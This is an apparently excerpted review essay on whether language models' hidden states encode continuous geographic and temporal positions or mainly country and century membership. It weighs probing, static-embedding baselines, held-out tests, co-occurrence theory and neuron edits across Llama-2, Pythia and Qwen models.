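Gurnee and Tegmark raised the problem themselves. Suppose the hidden state has a separate direction u(c) for each country c, all at right angles, and a place has a component of 1 along its own country's direction and 0 along the others. A probe can then use the weights

w = Σ latitude(c) × u(c)

where latitude(c) is the average latitude of the training places in country c. For any French town, this probe returns the latitude of France. The model would contain only a list of memberships, and the shape of the world would come entirely from the labels used to fit the probe.

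A probe that recovered only each place's country would score extremely well. Barenholtz predicted each test place's coordinates from its true country alone, using the average of that country's training places, and reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are above Llama-2-70B's 0.911. A small improvement in sorting places by country could therefore account for the whole rise from 7B to 70B. For example, a hypothetical probe could put most places at the centre of their own country and the rest in the country of some other place picked at random. It would match the 7B score if it misplaced 4.4% of places and the 70B score if it misplaced 2.8%.

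When Barenholtz replaced every Llama-2-7B prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. These figures allow a rough split of the 0.12 of variance that the probe leaves unexplained. About 0.03 comes from countries whose average predicted position is wrong, and the other 0.09 comes from individual places in the wrong position relative to the rest of their country. A larger model could reduce that scatter by representing the country more reliably or the place's position more precisely, and R² would rise either way.

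### Static embeddings as a baseline

Averaged word vectors reach an R² of about 0.5 on the same places, and the words that contribute to that score often have a recognisable link to the region. Barenholtz measured how similar each of 15,923 common words is to each place name, then correlated those similarities with the places' coordinates. Names of eastern places are more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names of western places to "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places to "dengue" and "madagascar". The correlations reach 0.45.

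One weakness of averaging is that "Victoria" gets the same vector whether it refers to the queen, the lake or the Australian state. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article its own 300-component vector. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. It is still a static embedding, but it represents one specific place or person.

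| Input to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
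| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Probes on the entity vectors match the R² of probes on Pythia-2.8B for places and nearly match that of probes on Llama-2-7B for years of death. Fixed word associations therefore contain much of what a probe recovers from these models, once the name has been matched to the right entity.

The static vectors compare less well on median error than on R². Pythia-2.8B has the same R² on places as the entity vectors but half their median error. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large ones can dominate it. Pythia evidently puts most places much closer to their true locations than the entity vectors do, and a minority much farther away. An error of 2,448 km is about the distance from London to Moscow, while Llama-2-7B's 758 km is closer to the distance from London to Zurich.

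The entity vectors also have two advantages over the language models. Barenholtz supplies each entity's identity, which a language model has to infer from the name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of the place list. The vectors cover 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the covered items are easier for every method. For example, Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude is 0.89 on places with an entity vector and 0.70 on places without one. Barenholtz therefore treats the baseline as proof that associations can perform this well, not as a fair competitor.

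The table also doesn't isolate model size, because the two language models differ in family and training text as well. Barenholtz tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters. The claim that larger models mainly get better at sorting into groups is therefore an extrapolation from two models to the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2.

### Order within countries and centuries

A direct test of position is whether a probe orders items correctly within a group. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what remained. A probe that recovers only the country scores zero. For latitude and longitude, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.05 with GloVe, 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia-2.8B, and 0.35 and 0.23 with Llama-2-7B. For historical figures' year of death, the correlation within centuries was no higher than 0.12 with any of these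 three inputs and only 0.14 with the entity vectors.

These values look damning, but a blurred map or timeline would give low correlations too. The deaths within one century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, far less than the typical error of the probe. Suppose the probe recovers every true position plus random noise, equally strong everywhere. If a share w of the variance lies within groups, then the correlation within groups should be

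r = √( w / (w + (1 − R²)/R²) )

The table compares this prediction with Barenholtz's results, using w = 0.004 for centuries, 0.04 for latitude within countries and 0.03 for longitude.

| Input to the probe | Year of death: expected, observed | Latitude: expected, observed | Longitude: expected, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06, 0.05 | 0.19, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.34, 0.20 | 0.32, 0.12 |
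| Llama-2-7B | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.48, 0.35 | 0.42, 0.23 |

For years of death, a continuous but imprecise timeline predicts the observed correlations almost exactly. Errors of this size are enough to weaken the ordering within a century, so the weak ordering is not evidence that the models store centuries instead of dates.

Probes on all three inputs order places within countries less well than a uniformly blurred map would, so they locate countries better than places inside them. But Llama-2-7B reaches about 73% of the correlation expected from such a map for latitude and 55% for longitude, compared with 59% and 38% for Pythia-2.8B. Its lead therefore probably includes some gain in position beyond what better country sorting would produce.

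The hidden states also contain more information about position than these probes extract. Nearly all the variance in coordinates lies between countries, so the probe's weights mostly separate countries. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything a linear map could predict from the country label. R² fell to 0.01 or less, but a new probe on the remainder still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53 for Llama-2-7B and 0.47 and 0.49 for Pythia-2.8B. The gap between the models is much narrower here than in overall R², which supports the view that most of Llama's lead comes from sorting places into countries.

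Word associations account for part of the remaining order. When Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could predict beyond country membership, Llama's correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions instead left them at 0.54 and 0.52. A better static embedding might account for more of it.

Even a correlation of 0.55 does not prove that the map is continuous. Large countries such as the United States and Russia contribute most of the variation within countries, so features for individual states or provinces would raise the correlation, and some of the names include the state. Repeating the removal test on Llama-2-7B, 13B and 70B would show whether order within countries improves with size, but nobody seems to have done this.

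### Associations that vary with distance

The debate so far has treated word associations as a source of group labels. They can also carry graded position, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove for word embeddings. They assume that how often two places or years occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between them:

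P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, P(i) and P(j) are their individual frequencies, and C is some function of distance. For words evenly spaced along a timeline, the main components of the embeddings are then waves. The first varies slowly from one end of the timeline to the other, and later ones oscillate faster. If C decays exponentially over a distance σ, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude of

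√( 2σ / (1 + σ²k²) )

so the slow waves are the strongest. A linear probe can recover the year by adding up waves until they approximate a straight line, and each faster wave it includes sharpens the result. Karkada and colleagues show that, with r components, the unexplained variance of a good probe falls roughly as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. Halving it takes twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map.

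The predicted patterns appear for historical years, both in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of a language model. For the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest components vary slowly across the map, as expected. The embeddings still arranged the months in a circle after every co-occurrence between two months was deleted, because words like "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season.

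Whether a model stores groups or positions is therefore a separate question from whether it relies on word associations. A larger model could learn finer positions from associations alone by retaining more of the weak, fast waves, and better sorting by country could come from something other than associations. Karkada and colleagues vary the number of components, not the size of the language model, so their theory suggests how a map could sharpen with size but doesn't show that it does.

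### Groups the probe has never seen

If the probe builds its map by adding up country features, it should fail on a country missing from its training set, because it never learned a weight for that country's feature. Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time, and did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. The table gives the average proximity error for each group when other members of the group were in the training set ("ordinary") and when the whole group was missing. Random predictions would give 0.5.

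| Group | Ordinary, 7B | Ordinary, 70B | Held out, 7B | Held out, 13B | Held out, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| US state | 0.144 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| New York borough | 0.331 | 0.262 | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.433 |
| Century of death | 0.129 | 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.119 |
| Decade of release | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
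| Year of headline | 0.258 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.200 |

Model size has little effect on the error for unseen countries, but this result is ambiguous because the ordinary error for countries doesn't improve with size either. US states provide clearer evidence. From 7B to 70B, the error falls by 0.023 for familiar states but by only 0.004 for unseen ones. The sorting account predicts this pattern because, on this account, the larger model identifies the state more reliably, but the probe needs examples from that state to turn the label into a location.

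For dates, most of the benefit of size remains when the probe is tested on years it has not seen. With larger models, the error for headlines falls by 0.076 on familiar years and by 0.064 on unseen ones. For works of art the reductions are 0.042 and 0.036, and for historical figures both are 0.014. Larger models therefore do more than help the probe recognise groups it has already seen. However, the probe has usually seen years on both sides of an unseen year, so features for longer periods could still help it estimate the date.

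The errors for unseen countries are well below 0.5, so separate country features cannot fully explain the probe's performance. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probe put an unseen country in roughly the right direction from the centre of the training data but at the wrong position. They suggest that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They call this weak evidence, because a hierarchy of groups could produce the same result. For example, a probe trained without France can still use a feature for Europe.

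Barenholtz removed that help by holding out whole continents. R² was then negative for every input, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average. Over all five continents, R² for latitude and longitude was −0.31 and −0.74 with Pythia-2.8B, and −0.22 and −0.64 with Llama-2-7B. When the Americas were held out, the median longitude error was 152.5 degrees with Llama-2-7B and 141.9 with GloVe.

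If a probe fails on a continent it wasn't fitted to, that counts against a simple map in which one direction in the hidden state tracks longitude everywhere. It doesn't show that the model sorts places into groups, because the failure could also occur if the model stores position as waves. A probe fitted to the eastern hemisphere can combine those waves to track longitude well there but very poorly across the Atlantic.

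Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods and held out each in turn. Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.19 and Pythia-2.8B 0.11, compared with −0.11 for GloVe and −0.27 for the entity vectors. On a random split, the entity vectors had been almost as accurate as Llama-2-7B. The language models therefore seem to encode time in a way that carries over to held-out periods better than static associations do, although an R² of 0.19 is still low.

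### One code for cities and lakes

A latitude probe could work by adding up separate directions for the latitudes of cities, lakes and buildings, even if the model has no shared representation of latitude. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left each of the less common entity types out of the training set in turn and tested the probe on it. For world places, proximity error on the missing type was 0.151 with the 7B model and 0.147 with the 70B model, compared with 0.120 and 0.113 when the type was included in training. The models therefore represent location in mostly the same way for different types of place.

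Errors on types left out of the probe's training fell between the 7B and 70B models in all six datasets, with the largest drops for headlines (0.289 to 0.219) and US places (0.262 to 0.203). But it is not clear that larger models represent different types in a more unified way. The extra error from leaving a type out fell from 0.056 to 0.030 for US places but rose from 0.081 to 0.112 for songs, films and books. The predicted dates for these works were still in nearly the right order, so much of the error came from a whole type's dates being shifted together.

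Even if the model represents cities and lakes with a common code, the probe could still be sorting by country, because it can place a Canadian lake using a feature for Canada that it learned from Canadian cities.

### Neurons and edits

A pattern found in individual neurons is harder to attribute to the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights. Some of these neurons track latitude, longitude or date across every type of entity in a dataset. The model learned them from next-word prediction, without coordinates as labels. If such a neuron adds up country features in geographical order, that order comes from the language model rather than the probe.

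Gurnee and Tegmark tested what these neurons do only in Llama-2-7B. They changed the predicted decade with a time neuron. They also set single neurons to zero while the model read Wikipedia and recorded where its predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, the worst cases were mainly labels for types of climate. For another, the word to be predicted was "Europe" in five of the ten worst cases, so that neuron could as easily signal which continent a place is in as its position. For the two time neurons, most of the worst cases were the first words of titles, such as the title of the album that included a 1993 single.

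Chen and colleagues edited the hidden states of city names in GPT-Neo and then asked the model which country each city was in. Shifting the states so that a probe read a more accurate location raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, while shifting them the other way lowered it by 0.50. The large drop suggests that the model uses the location information, though pushing a hidden state far outside its normal range could also disrupt the answer. The experiment used one size of GPT-Neo and tested only the country, so it cannot show whether the model relies on a city's position on a map or its membership in a country.

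The only set of edits that allows a comparison of model sizes comes from *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024), which shifts hidden states along the directions that best predict a model's own answers about birth years, latitudes, populations and similar quantities. In one example, pushing the hidden state for Karl Popper along a birth-year direction moved Llama-2-13B's answer from 1902 to 1929, then 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012. The answers move in jumps, but an on-off label for a century would not produce such a series.

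Heinzerling and Inui measured the effect of an edit as the rank correlation between its strength and the number the model gave. They also measured side effects, such as a change in the answer about a city's population after an edit along the latitude direction. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for others in Llama-2-7B, and 0.85 and 0.58 in Llama-2-13B. The smaller model may rely more on a general code for large and small numbers, while the larger one has a more specific code for each property.

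This is evidence of a better-organised representation in the larger model, but it comes from only two models and from well-known entities. Some side effects are also legitimate, since a later birth implies a later death. The averages also need caution, because a separate result of 0.55 for longitude in the 13B model is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.07.

In the widest comparison, *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied how ten instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, represent years written in the prompt. It found neurons that respond more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874", with each digit entered separately. In several models, most clearly the largest, the average activity of these neurons was lowest near the present and rose with the logarithm of the distance from it. This logarithmic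 fit generally improved with size, reaching an R² of 0.756 for past years in the best layer of Qwen2.5-72B. Choosing the best layer somewhat favours deep models. More importantly, the prompt supplies the year, so the result shows how the models represent distance in time, not whether they know when anybody lived.

### A grid that gains detail

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that a model represents position with a hierarchical mesh of reference points at several levels of detail, such as continents, countries and cities. A place's hidden state would combine the nearest points at each level. Larger models would have more points and finer levels, down to neighbourhoods within a city, and would match names to points more accurately. Such a structure would make the two readings compatible, because a model would come to represent position by sorting places into ever smaller groups. Nobody has extracted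 such a mesh from models of several sizes.

Models' answers to direct questions suggest that coarse geographic knowledge improves first as size increases. In *GPSBench*, Qwen3-235B made two-thirds fewer errors than Qwen3-8B when matching coordinates to countries, about a third fewer for provinces and hardly any fewer for cities. Some city-level detail is achievable, since Gemini-2.5-Pro got 23.0% of cities and 96.5% of countries right, but Google has not disclosed that model's size.

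*How does a blind model see the earth*, a 2025 LessWrong post, shows a similar progression in pictures. It asked models whether each point on a grid of coordinates was land or water, and mapped the probabilities of the two answers. Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters answered "land" everywhere. At 7 billion, the map had smooth blobs where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and larger models drew recognisable continents. If the small models had only memorised the coordinates of well-known cities, their maps would probably show spots of land around those cities instead. The progression would fit either a mesh that gains finer levels or a sum of waves that gains faster ones. The post deliberately does not score the maps. A version of one Qwen2.5 model specialised for programming drew a much worse map than the general version, so the answers depend on later training as well as on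 size.
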